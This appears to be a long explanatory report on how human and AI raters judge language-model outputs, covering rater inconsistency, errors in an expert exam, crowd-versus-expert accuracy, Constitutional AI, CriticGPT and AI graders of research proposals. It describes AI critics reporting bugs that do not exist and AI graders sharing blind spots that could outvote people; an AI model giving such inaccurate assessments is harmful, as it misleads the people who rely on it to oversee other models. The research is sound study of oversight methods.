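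The paper proposes four consistency checks. A lab can show a rater the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, change the order of the items, or compare the rater's answers to different questions about the same value. The researchers applied some of these checks to two public datasets of prompts or answers that people had scored on a long numerical scale.

In one of the datasets, PRISM, researchers found 44 cases in which a rater had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person had scored a routine exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Because the researchers had selected inconsistent cases, these figures don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. In the second dataset, PluriHarms, raters score how harmful a prompt is. When a rater judged two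 prompts that meant the same thing, the scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One rater scored a request for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested what would happen if a developer filtered out the less consistent raters. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes and measured consistency by comparing how much each rater's scores varied within a theme and within random sets of prompts the same rater had scored. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. By a different count in an appendix, which used simulated panels of five, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more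 consistent half voted and on 11 when only the less consistent half did.

So filtering would noticeably change a safety dataset, but the researchers say nobody has yet shown that it produces a better reward model. The filter also removes the more permissive raters, so a developer who applied it as a routine clean-up would make the model stricter without having decided to.

The measure may also penalise careful judgement. A rater who gives every prompt about hacking a 90 counts as more consistent than one who gives 10 to a question about password strength and 95 to a request for ransomware. Comparing each rater's spread within a theme with their usual spread corrects for raters who use the whole scale, but not for those who draw finer distinctions within a topic.

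There was no obvious group of bad raters to remove, either. Inconsistency varied gradually from person to person, and age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of it. An unsteady preference can also be informative. Someone who would choose answer A on three days out of four weakly prefers A, and enough labels will reveal that. Filtering is easier to justify for non-attitudes, where there is no preference to recover, and for raters who respond to a prompt's wording rather than its meaning, because collecting more of their labels only repeats the bias.

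Checking how consistently raters judge the same item twice costs little. The paper recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. On a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 bill. The developer can then give inconsistent ratings less weight, or fix the prompts that nobody rates consistently, without dropping any raters.

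### Errors in an expert-written exam

Experts make mistakes that other experts miss. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, written by nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to check the exam's chemistry and biology questions against published research. It concluded that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

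This is partly because the exam's organisers accepted a question for review only if leading models got it wrong. A question with a wrong answer key easily passes that test, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models solve 85% of the sound ones. About 142 sound questions remain, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 26%. A lab that asks its raters for tasks its model can't do takes the same risk, and in training the faulty key would reward the wrong answer.

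Expert reviewers with graduate degrees then examined each question, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify the full solution. The organisers also offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. These prizes may not have helped, because they gave authors a strong reason to write questions that models would get wrong.

The organisers replied in the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI's *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Before release, they had recruited students from leading American universities to solve samples of 200 questions in full. They estimated the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole public exam. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found about 18%. That figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if a single dissenting expert had been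 enough to flag a question. They argue that lone reviewers also make mistakes. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. Some questions also draw on the question writers' unpublished laboratory experience, and some ask only for the most plausible of the listed options.

This is a good reason to use several reviewers and hear from the author, and it explains much of the gap between the two estimates. Even so, almost one in five questions in those subjects are still in dispute. The organisers also offered a bounty for reporting errors and promised a continually updated version of the exam.

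In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) later rechecked all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation. The team then had several models attempt each question eight times and compared the results. In-house experts made the final decision and approved 668 questions unchanged. For faulty but repairable questions, two teams of experts proposed corrections independently, and an adjudicator chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions, including a chemistry problem whose original molecular masses made its own equation impossible to satisfy. The other 689 went into an "uncertain" set, with a note on what kind of specialist might resolve each one.

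Some of the 1,143 revisions corrected explanations rather than answers, and explanations don't affect a model's score. Models scored roughly 30 to 40 percentage points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. Some of that gain may be circular, because the team had used models' attempts to help decide which answers were wrong. Training datasets could usefully include an uncertain set too, because an adjudicator who must label every item will sometimes guess, and the dataset won't show which labels are guesses.

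### Raters who use AI, and how to pay for care

A rater who pastes the task into a chatbot can defeat several of these controls. The chatbot may pass the qualification test and most golden questions, and raters who use the same one will tend to agree. The lab also pays an expert's rate for a judgement the chatbot could have given for a few cents, and the chatbot may make the same errors the lab hired the expert to find.

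Mercor says it uses monitoring software to confirm that people are working during the hours they bill and aren't using AI to critique AI. A spokeswoman told Bindley that the software has caught some contractors using AI this way. Bindley doesn't say how many, and a count of those caught would be too low because software on a work computer can't detect a chatbot open on a phone. A lab could also include questions that popular chatbots are known to get wrong. A rater who repeatedly gives the same wrong answers as a chatbot probably got them from it. Using AI isn't always cheating, since some projects, such as Skywork AI's, allow it.

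Monitoring is partly a response to how vendors pay. Raters paid per task earn more by rushing, while those paid by the hour can earn more by working slowly. In its 2022 project, Anthropic found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour, than on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where it paid per task. But the Mechanical Turk raters worked much faster and supplied about 80% of the data.

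Researchers have designed payments that depend on the quality of the label. Where the right answer is known, one option is a quadratic score. Raters state how confident they are in their answer and lose the square of the difference between that number and the outcome (1 if they are right, 0 if they are wrong). Someone who is 70% sure and says so loses 0.21 points on average (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²). Claiming to be certain would lose them 0.30 on average, so raters do better by reporting their real confidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, raters saw a score of this kind during training, but they all earned a flat $35 an hour.

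When a lab has no known answers to check raters against, it can pay them a bonus for matching another rater. A simple bonus encourages raters to give whatever verdict is most common. Researchers studying a method called peer prediction correct for this by subtracting how often the two raters' verdicts match on different items. The two reviewers in the kappa example would match 80% of the time on the same answers and 58% of the time on different answers, and would earn a bonus for the 22-point difference. A rater who accepted everything would match an ordinary reviewer 70% of the time in both cases and earn nothing.

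Such a bonus still pays raters who get their answers from the same chatbot, and a psychiatrist who holds an unusual but defensible view earns less. It therefore suits factual checks better than questions of professional judgement. Even for factual checks, the lab needs some golden questions to make sure raters aren't earning the bonus by making the same mistake.

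## When experts and crowds give different answers

A physician's judgement costs more than a crowd rater's and takes longer to arrange, but it is more likely to be right on a medical question. For the price of one expert judgement, a lab can often buy several from the crowd, either all on the same answer or spread across different answers to cover more topics. A large crowd may also resemble the model's users more closely than a handful of specialists do.

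For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that judge images as well as text, researchers offered expert raters $250 an hour. Eleven crowd raters who each take as long as one expert would cost less only if each earned under $23 an hour. The task also affects how long experts take. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), legal experts took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two answers and 4.73 minutes to grade with a rubric. Their comparisons were also better at identifying the answers that the researchers had deliberately made better.

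### What more votes can fix

Suppose raters decide which of two answers is correct. An expert is right 85% of the time and each crowd rater 65%, and the crowd raters make their mistakes independently. The chance that most of them are right is:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

Here n is the number of raters, p is the chance that any one of them is right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from n. With five raters, the chances that exactly three, four or five are right are 33.6%, 31.2% and 11.6%, so the majority is right about 76% of the time. Eleven raters match the expert:

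| Crowd votes | Each rater right 65% of the time | Each right 45% of the time | 65% on average, with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 45% | 65% |
| 5 | 76% | 41% | 76% |
| 11 | 85% | 37% | 79% |
| 21 | 92% | 32% | 80% |

On hard items, where each crowd rater is right only 45% of the time, extra votes make the result worse. A lab that measures only average accuracy can miss this. If crowd raters are right 70% of the time on four fifths of the items and 45% on the rest, their average is 65%. A majority vote of eleven raters raises overall accuracy to 81% but lowers accuracy on the hard items, where the lab most needs help, to 37%.

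The last column shows what happens when raters make the same mistakes. On a fifth of the questions, every crowd rater chooses an answer that is fluent but false. On the rest, each rater is right 81% of the time, so average accuracy is again 65%. Five votes give 76% accuracy, the same as with independent raters, so a lab that tried only panels of five would not notice the problem. But adding more votes cannot raise accuracy above 80%.

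A reward model can tolerate random errors, so a lab training one may do better by spreading its crowd votes over more prompts instead of collecting eleven per prompt. This doesn't help with errors that voters share.

### Comparisons with known answers

The gap between experts and other capable people was wide on GPQA, a 2024 set of 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to look up. Skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. They got 34% right, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), compared with 25% for guessing. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the field got 65% right, or 74% excluding mistakes they identified in retrospect.

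Voting can still pick the right answer at a 34% success rate if there are four options and the wrong votes are spread evenly over the other three. But GPQA Diamond, the best-known subset, contains only questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so the crowd fails on it by design. The human scores are no longer a useful standard for models, since GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on the subset, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. The human scores measured people's knowledge, and nobody trained a model on the two groups' answers to see what difference it made.

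Medical advice is a closer parallel to ordinary rating work. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 patients' questions from an online health service. Four physicians judged 56% of its answers to be of high accuracy and 44% of low accuracy. The researchers then ran three experiments with 100 lay people each, using 30 answers of each kind and 30 that doctors had written for the service. In one experiment, participants read ten answers without knowing who wrote them. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors'.

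Lay readers accepted most of the inaccurate advice, but the study doesn't show that they preferred it to a doctor's, because the difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. If an inaccurate answer convinces 87% of readers, a majority of eleven readers will accept it more than 99% of the time. The participants were imagining themselves as patients, and the answers were short and came from an old model, so the percentages may not hold today. Shekar and colleagues did not train a model on the judgements.

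Crowd raters can also agree with one another while judging something other than what the lab wants to measure. For SummEval, a 2021 dataset, three experts and five crowd raters scored the same 1,600 news summaries on qualities such as coherence and relevance. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared their scores using correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. One crowd rater's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, but the correlation between the crowd's average and the experts' was never above 0.072.

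Sixteen different programs wrote the summaries. Differences between the programs explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, no more than chance would produce. The crowd's scores depended more on the news article being summarized. The experts saw one another's first scores before giving their final ones, and Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right. But if the crowd was partly rating the articles, adding more raters would have made the scores more precise without removing the articles' influence.

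Some self-declared experts are no more accurate than the crowd. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested how well people could tell whether "they" in a text was singular or plural. Native English speakers from a crowdwork platform scored 68.5% if they had said they were experts in English and 69.0% if they had not. Local students with relevant training scored 80.8%, although English was their second language. The researchers suspect the platform hadn't made clear that the study needed people with knowledge of linguistics. A lab that hires self-declared experts without testing them may pay more for the same accuracy.

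### Comparisons without known answers

Most preferences that labs collect can't be checked against a correct answer, so researchers can measure how much experts and crowds differ but can't tell which group is right. MultiPref, a 2024 dataset, has 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd raters and two experts who had passed a screening judged each pair. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that on about 39% of the pairs, raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference.

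*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd raters also agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the other disagreements one group called a tie. Expertise may not explain all of these differences, because across the whole dataset two experts judging the same pair gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time. Two teams of experts would therefore sometimes disagree too, but MultiPref has only two experts per pair, so it can't be used to measure how often.

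When Jha ranked the six models by how often they won, the experts' verdicts and the crowd's produced the same order. The match was partly luck. Jha estimates that switching from one group to the other would move at least one model in 28% of similar six-model rankings and 86% of ten-model rankings.

Experts and lay readers disagreed far more about creative writing. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 trained writers and three language models imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. The same writers and 131 lay readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. When the models worked only from a prompt, the writers preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time, while the lay readers preferred the AI's. After the models were fine-tuned on each author's complete works, the writers preferred the AI passage 62%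 of the time. Lay readers still favoured the fine-tuned models' passages by a wider margin than trained writers did, according to *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025).

The lay readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while the writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax. A reward model trained on the lay readers' first-round choices would have rewarded the models' prose, and one trained on the writers' choices would have penalised it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon didn't try this, since they fine-tuned on the authors' books, not on anyone's judgements.

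Using language models as judges can't settle whether to trust experts or the crowd, because the group they agree with more differs between studies. The largest model that Narayanan tested as a judge of summaries had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd. On MultiPref, all three of Jha's model judges agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points.

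### Whether the difference reaches the trained model

There is much less evidence on how these disagreements affect training. Jha suspects that reversed verdicts matter more in training than in a ranking, because a reward model learns from each comparison separately, but did not test this. *RE-PO* (2025) trained two small models on MultiPref, once with ordinary DPO and once with a version that also estimates how reliable each of the 227 raters is. The second version did better on AlpacaEval 2, a test graded by a language model. Differences among raters therefore affected the result, but the method weighted individual raters and did not compare experts with the crowd.

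NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference comes closer to testing specialist raters. Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on comparisons from general raters, from people with science and mathematics degrees, and from software engineers. They then measured how often each reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, using two tests called RM-Bench and JudgeBench:

| Who made the comparisons | RM-Bench maths | RM-Bench code | JudgeBench maths | JudgeBench code |
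|---|---|---|---|---|
| General raters | 79.8% | 63.1% | 82.1% | 59.5% |
| Science and maths graduates | 79.9% | 68.5% | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Software engineers | 71.4% | 65.5% | 83.9% | 54.8% |

The reward model trained on the engineers' comparisons was worse at judging code than the one trained on the science graduates'. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because they told the engineers to consider comments and coding style, while the tests measure only whether the code is correct. The engineers may have judged well by the standard they were given. The three sets of comparisons also differed in prompts and size, ranging from 4,918 in science to 18,638 in the general set, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of expertise.

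A reward model trained on all three sets did better, scoring 84.5% on RM-Bench's maths questions and 69.3% on its code. Training a Llama model against this reward model raised its score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0. Its score on the coding tasks in WildBench, another test based on real requests, rose from 51.7 to 62.0. But the team did not train a chat model on the general raters' comparisons alone, so we don't know how much the specialists contributed to these gains.

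### What a rater's verdict is for

If a crowd and a physician disagree about a drug dose, the lab should normally believe the physician. But it's not obvious that the physician's view should count for more than anyone else's on whether a chatbot should give its opinion on abortion. Coyne explains the difference through three roles a rater can have, each of which calls for different people and a different way of combining their answers.

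A company can use raters to apply its own standards to cases its staff have no time to review. It should then choose people who judge as its staff would, and it can overrule them. This arrangement suits questions of style, such as whether a model should sound excited or neutral, because a company has a legitimate say in how its product sounds.

Raters who provide evidence help the company learn something it doesn't know. For facts about the world, the raters need relevant knowledge, and a majority verdict is usually good enough. If the company wants to know what a community thinks, such as whether people find a song lyric offensive, it needs a representative sample or people who know the community well. It should also keep the percentages, because recording only the majority view would lose information such as a 60–40 split.

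Raters with authority decide a question instead of giving information about it. No individual rater has this authority, but Coyne argues that a group can acquire it if the group is randomly chosen or representative and the company agrees to accept its decisions. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". Its members need no special knowledge.

A drug's safe dose depends on what it does in the body, regardless of who is asked. Physicians can be wrong about it, but the way to find out is to gather better evidence, not to poll people who have none. It is different when a frail patient has to choose between a treatment that may add three months of life in hospital and one that would let her stay at home. A physician can estimate the added time, but can't learn from medical training how much it is worth to her. If a model has to follow a general policy on how strongly to recommend treatment,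 physicians have no special claim to set it.

Many real questions mix the two. Coyne's examples include whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He assigns this question to a group with authority because refusing raises a question of democratic legitimacy, even though he accepts that who won is a matter of fact. This seems to me his weakest assignment, since a majority could then vote to have a model withhold something true. It would be safer to settle who won by evidence and vote only on how the model handles the subject.

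Coyne recommends collecting judgements on different qualities separately, with different raters where necessary. He acknowledges that this does not settle how to weigh the results against one another. He warns that a company can present its raters as independent experts or public representatives while still controlling the outcome, which makes the company look less responsible for harm from its model than it is.

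### Asking a crowd about values

To find out what people think, a lab needs the right mix of raters as well as enough of them. Suppose 60% of younger users and 20% of older users prefer a blunt answer, and the two groups are equally large. Overall, 40% of users prefer it. If four fifths of the raters are young, 52% of raters will choose the blunt answer, even though most users don't prefer it. Recruiting more raters from the same source won't correct this. The lab can give older raters' votes more weight, but only if it knows which raters are older and has recruited enough of them.

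People may also use the same word to ask for different things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses 1,500 written responses from people in 75 countries. In 49% of the responses, people asked for truthfulness, but some meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion, and a few meant unpopular views. People also disagreed about how human a model should seem and whether it should have guardrails. Many distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, a distinction that a choice between two answers can't record.

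In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI tried to collect the reasons behind people's choices. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each saw up to 20 invented prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four answers to each. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (the model should avoid this) to +10 (the model should do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, which other participants did not see.

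The team used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or contradictory, which left about 15,000 for 986 prompts. It released them in two versions. The full version has an average of 15.4 criteria per prompt, many of which conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for instance, some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted Islamic context or the drawbacks for women. The core version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. Language models helped merge and choose these, and people reviewed the result.

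In the full version, each criterion that an answer meets adds:

contribution = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

The total is then divided by the highest possible score. A criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one that a single person rated, if their average ratings are the same. But averaging hides disagreement. If half the participants rate a criterion +10 and the other half −10, it contributes nothing, just like a criterion that nobody cares about.

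To test the scores, 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones ranked fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. When the rubric scored one answer above another, individual participants agreed a little over 60% of the time. The full version put 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd's average ranking, and the core version 76%. The match with the crowd is closer largely because individuals disagree with one another. If 60% of participants prefer answer A to answer B, a rubric that scores A higher matches the crowd's ranking but only 60% of the individual rankings.

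The 75% figure may overstate the agreement. Participants ranked three answers to each prompt, one of which was rewritten to meet more of the rubric's criteria. On the four original answers, the full version matched the crowd's rankings on only 61% of pairs and the core version on 58%, even though the participants who ranked them had also helped write the rubrics. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two tests are hard to compare because the answers were so different.

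OpenAI also acknowledges that the participants chose to take part, the prompts were synthetic, and the ready-made criteria may have influenced what people wrote. The core version favours the dominant views in the group. Women in rural Senegal, whom the polygyny question most concerns, probably had little say in it. OpenAI used the rubrics to compare existing models and did not report training one on them. It describes the rubrics as the participants' views and not its own, so in Coyne's terms CoVal supplies evidence about preferences but gives the crowd no authority.

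### The case against relying on experts

Experts are often a narrow group. All 28 writers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study were between 25 and 35 and lived in the United States, and 27 of them had taken or were taking a master's degree in creative writing. They may be good judges of what literary magazines publish, but they don't necessarily represent readers in general. A person who wants a pleasant bedtime story isn't wrong to prefer the clearer of two stories, even if experts prefer the other.

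Experts' preferences can also depend on their seniority. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors compared answers from AMIE, Google's medical AI system, with answers from the doctors who wrote up the cases. Junior doctors preferred AMIE's answer 67% of the time, those in advanced training 55%, and senior consultants 36%. The consultants may have spotted problems that the others missed, or they may have preferred answers written the way consultants write. A lab that hires ophthalmologists without specifying seniority will get a different reward depending on who is available.

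Experts' ratings can reflect professional habits that have little to do with the quality of an answer. In Shekar and colleagues' study, three physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them well below the doctors' answers for accuracy. Six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference. Because the two groups were different people, knowing the source may not explain the whole gap, but hiding it from raters has no downside.

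Experts may also know less than their qualifications suggest. Jafari and colleagues, whose three psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. The assumption that an expert is right 85% of the time would be badly wrong for such predictions. Psychiatrists still know a great deal about what to say to someone in danger, and a crowd would probably do no better, so this is a reason to check what experts are good at rather than to replace them.

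People can reject an answer that satisfies experts. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) describes a study in urban India in which participants chose between two chatbots. Verity declined to prescribe medication, while Max offered the treatment they expected from a doctor. Of the 50 participants with more education, 64% preferred Verity, and of the 50 with less, 72% preferred Max. Many felt that a consultation should end in some treatment. Their preference doesn't justify unnecessary medication, but it suggests that they may ignore a chatbot that offers nothing in its place, a risk that a panel of physicians could easily miss.

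### Dividing the work

A lab can start by splitting "which answer is better?" into narrower questions, and asking of each whether it has an answer that doesn't depend on who is judging. For the man with the tight chest, the division might look like this:

| Question about the reply | Who should judge | How to use their verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Does it get him to emergency care? | Physicians, without seeing who wrote the reply | Take the majority, and investigate any split |
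| Would he understand it and act on it? | People like the users, including those with little education | Report the results for each group |
| Does it have the right tone for the product? | Raters trained on the company's guidelines | Check them against the company's own staff |
| How hard should it press him if he refuses to go? | A representative panel, after physicians explain the risks | Follow a voting rule agreed in advance |

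Some factual questions don't need physicians. To find out which, a lab can have experts settle the answers to a few hundred sample items, collect at least eleven crowd votes on each, and calculate how accurate panels of one, five and eleven would have been. It should do this separately for each type of question, since an overall average can hide low accuracy on the hard ones. If accuracy keeps rising towards the experts' level as panels grow, the crowd can replace the experts, provided its votes cost less. If accuracy levels off short of that or falls, the lab needs more knowledgeable people or has to give the crowd a way to check the claims.

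Experts should review the items on which the crowd is divided, a random sample of its unanimous verdicts, and everything on subjects where a mistake could seriously hurt someone. Sending them only the divided items would save money and catch many close calls, but it would miss the fluent false answers, because the crowd agrees on those.

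## How AI assists or replaces human raters

Panels of physicians, lay readers and company staff are slow and expensive, so developers use language models for part of the judging. In one arrangement, the model only assists the human rater. For example, a physician rating a reply to a man with a tight chest might see a model-written note that the reply never mentions an ambulance. The physician checks the note, then rates the reply.

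In a second arrangement, a model grades replies against criteria that a person wrote. For HealthBench, physicians decide once what a good reply contains and may never see the replies themselves. In the third, developers write general principles, such as that a model should direct people in danger to help, and a model decides how the principles apply to each reply. People still choose the principles, and careful developers have people check a sample of the model's judgments.

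### Constitutional AI and CriticGPT

Anthropic made the third arrangement well known with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), named after its short list of written principles. A model answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, criticised each answer against a principle drawn at random from the list, then rewrote the answer. Anthropic fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. That model then wrote pairs of answers to new prompts, and another model chose the answer that better fitted a principle. These choices helped train the reward model for reinforcement learning.

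Anthropic's researchers still wrote the 16 principles, and the reward model learned from about 135,000 comparisons in which people had picked the more helpful answer and about 183,000 in which a model had picked the less harmful one. Crowd raters also judged the finished models. But people now influenced the harmlessness labels only through a page of principles, and a badly worded principle could affect thousands of comparisons before anyone noticed.

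OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, assists human raters by writing critiques of ChatGPT's answers, mostly of code. To train and test it, OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. Because OpenAI knew where these bugs were, it could count how many a reviewer caught.

CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, according to OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases when the code contained errors ChatGPT had made by itself. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless.

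CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone but made fewer false reports, so their main contribution was to reject false reports. "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" warns that an invented bug can mislead a rater into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided.

False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain an error, and an AI critic flags 80 of them but also flags 180 of the 900 correct ones. Only 31% of its 260 flags are right. Raters who accept every flag will mark down 180 good answers, but if they learn that most flags are wrong, they may start to ignore the right ones too.

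Models can still help raters a lot, as Skywork AI found when it let its raters consult them and search the web.

### Rubrics without physicians

In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) removed human answers and human rubrics from training. The model writes eight answers to a question. A frozen copy of the original model combines them into one improved answer, then writes at least five yes-or-no criteria that describe it, such as "recommends consulting a medical professional". GPT-4o checks each of the eight answers against the criteria, and each answer's reward is the share of criteria it meets. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as it would with a physician's rubric.

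The researchers tried this on three small models, with HealthBench conversations as prompts. They set aside 500 conversations for testing and scored the models' answers with the physicians' rubrics. Scores rose by up to 30% relative to the starting model. On all three models, the criteria the models wrote themselves worked better than asking GPT-4o whether an answer matched the combined answer. On two of the three, they worked about as well as training with the physicians' rubrics.

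The method works because a model's attempts differ where it is uncertain, and comparing them can expose a mistake. On competition mathematics questions with checkable answers, the combined answer differed from the most common answer among the attempts on 5% to 7% of questions, and it was right in more than 80% of those cases. On about 1% of questions, it was right even though all eight attempts were wrong.

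Usually, though, the combined answer can only be as good as the replies it draws on. If all eight replies tell the man with the tight chest to rest, the combined answer will probably tell him to rest too, and the rubric will reward that advice. As training makes the model's answers more alike, there is also less disagreement to learn from, and Jayalath and colleagues found that the gains level off.

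The experiment is therefore weak evidence about fields without good reference answers, even though it used none in training. Medicine has textbooks and guidelines, which the models had probably learned from in pretraining, and physicians had already written the rubrics used to show that the method worked. On a legal question that no court has decided, eight answers might agree only because the model makes the same guess each time, and nobody would have a rubric to check them against. As in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the same model also graded the answers in both training and testing.

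### How closely graders match experts

GDPval, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, covers work products such as legal briefs and engineering designs from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared AI models' work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so OpenAI trained an automated grader to predict their choices. The grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

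The grader falls further short than the five-point gap suggests, because a grader could agree with experts more than 71% of the time. If ties are ignored and every expert has the same chance of picking the side that most experts would favour, that chance must be about 82% for two experts to agree 71% of the time. A grader that always picked the majority's side would then match an individual expert about 82% of the time. A grader that matches them 66% of the time picks the majority's side only about 75% of the time. OpenAI described the grader as less reliable than experts and did not use it to replace them.

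AI graders do better on narrower questions. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classifies how models respond when a user disagrees with them. Overall, two graders, a Llama model and GPT-5.4-mini, each matched about 82% of 320 human labels, with a kappa of 0.67. On the question of what happened to the disputed claim, however, kappa was only 0.52 for Llama and 0.40 for GPT-5.4-mini. The two human annotators also agreed least on this question, so its wording or the cases themselves, rather than the graders, may explain the lower agreement.

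### Judging research proposals

Research plans are harder to judge because they have no answer key and may take months to prove right or wrong. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

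At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. From transcripts of the discussions, the team attributed 17% of the disagreements to someone misreading the proposal, 23% to different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% to different views of how much weight to give importance, novelty and feasibility.

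Overall agreement was still only 49% after discussion. But when researchers said after the discussion that they were strongly confident, others who had not taken part agreed with them 68% of the time. The team kept only the strongly confident judgements, required the two scores in each pair to differ by at least two points, and limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs.

Many of the pairs combined proposals from different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the original rater. The proposal with the higher score matched the label 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs for which one other researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.

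The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. The rest scored between about 41% and the high fifties, a range that chance could explain. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), and two scored near chance and one below it. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so their ranking means little, but there is no sign that newer models do better.

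The human lead also needs careful interpretation, because the 77% applies to pairs chosen because one researcher was sure about them. On the unfiltered pairs, the experts could barely predict one another. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that both sides had too few resources. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and apparently could not search the web. The test compares quick opinions, and either side might do better with more time.

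The models lost some accuracy by giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, even though they and the researchers had both been instructed not to dwell on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which would mean it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. When the team hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

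### Shared blind spots

The case for replacing human raters is based on cost and on results like those from HealthBench. Jayalath and colleagues expect human annotation to become the bottleneck in specialised fields and propose using computing power instead. Baig and colleagues think safety research will probably still need human data, at least to measure what models can do.

AI raters are clearly cheaper than human raters, but whether they judge as well depends on the task. They come close to human raters on narrow questions in well-documented fields, fall somewhat short when judging GDPval's professional work, and do little better than chance when judging research proposals.

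The critics mainly worry that models make the same mistakes, so a second model that agrees with the first only seems to confirm its grade. *TASTE* is fairly good evidence for this. Models from several companies tended to reward proposals for answering the question, so a panel of them would have outvoted the researchers. Comparing the models' grades with human labels revealed this tendency.

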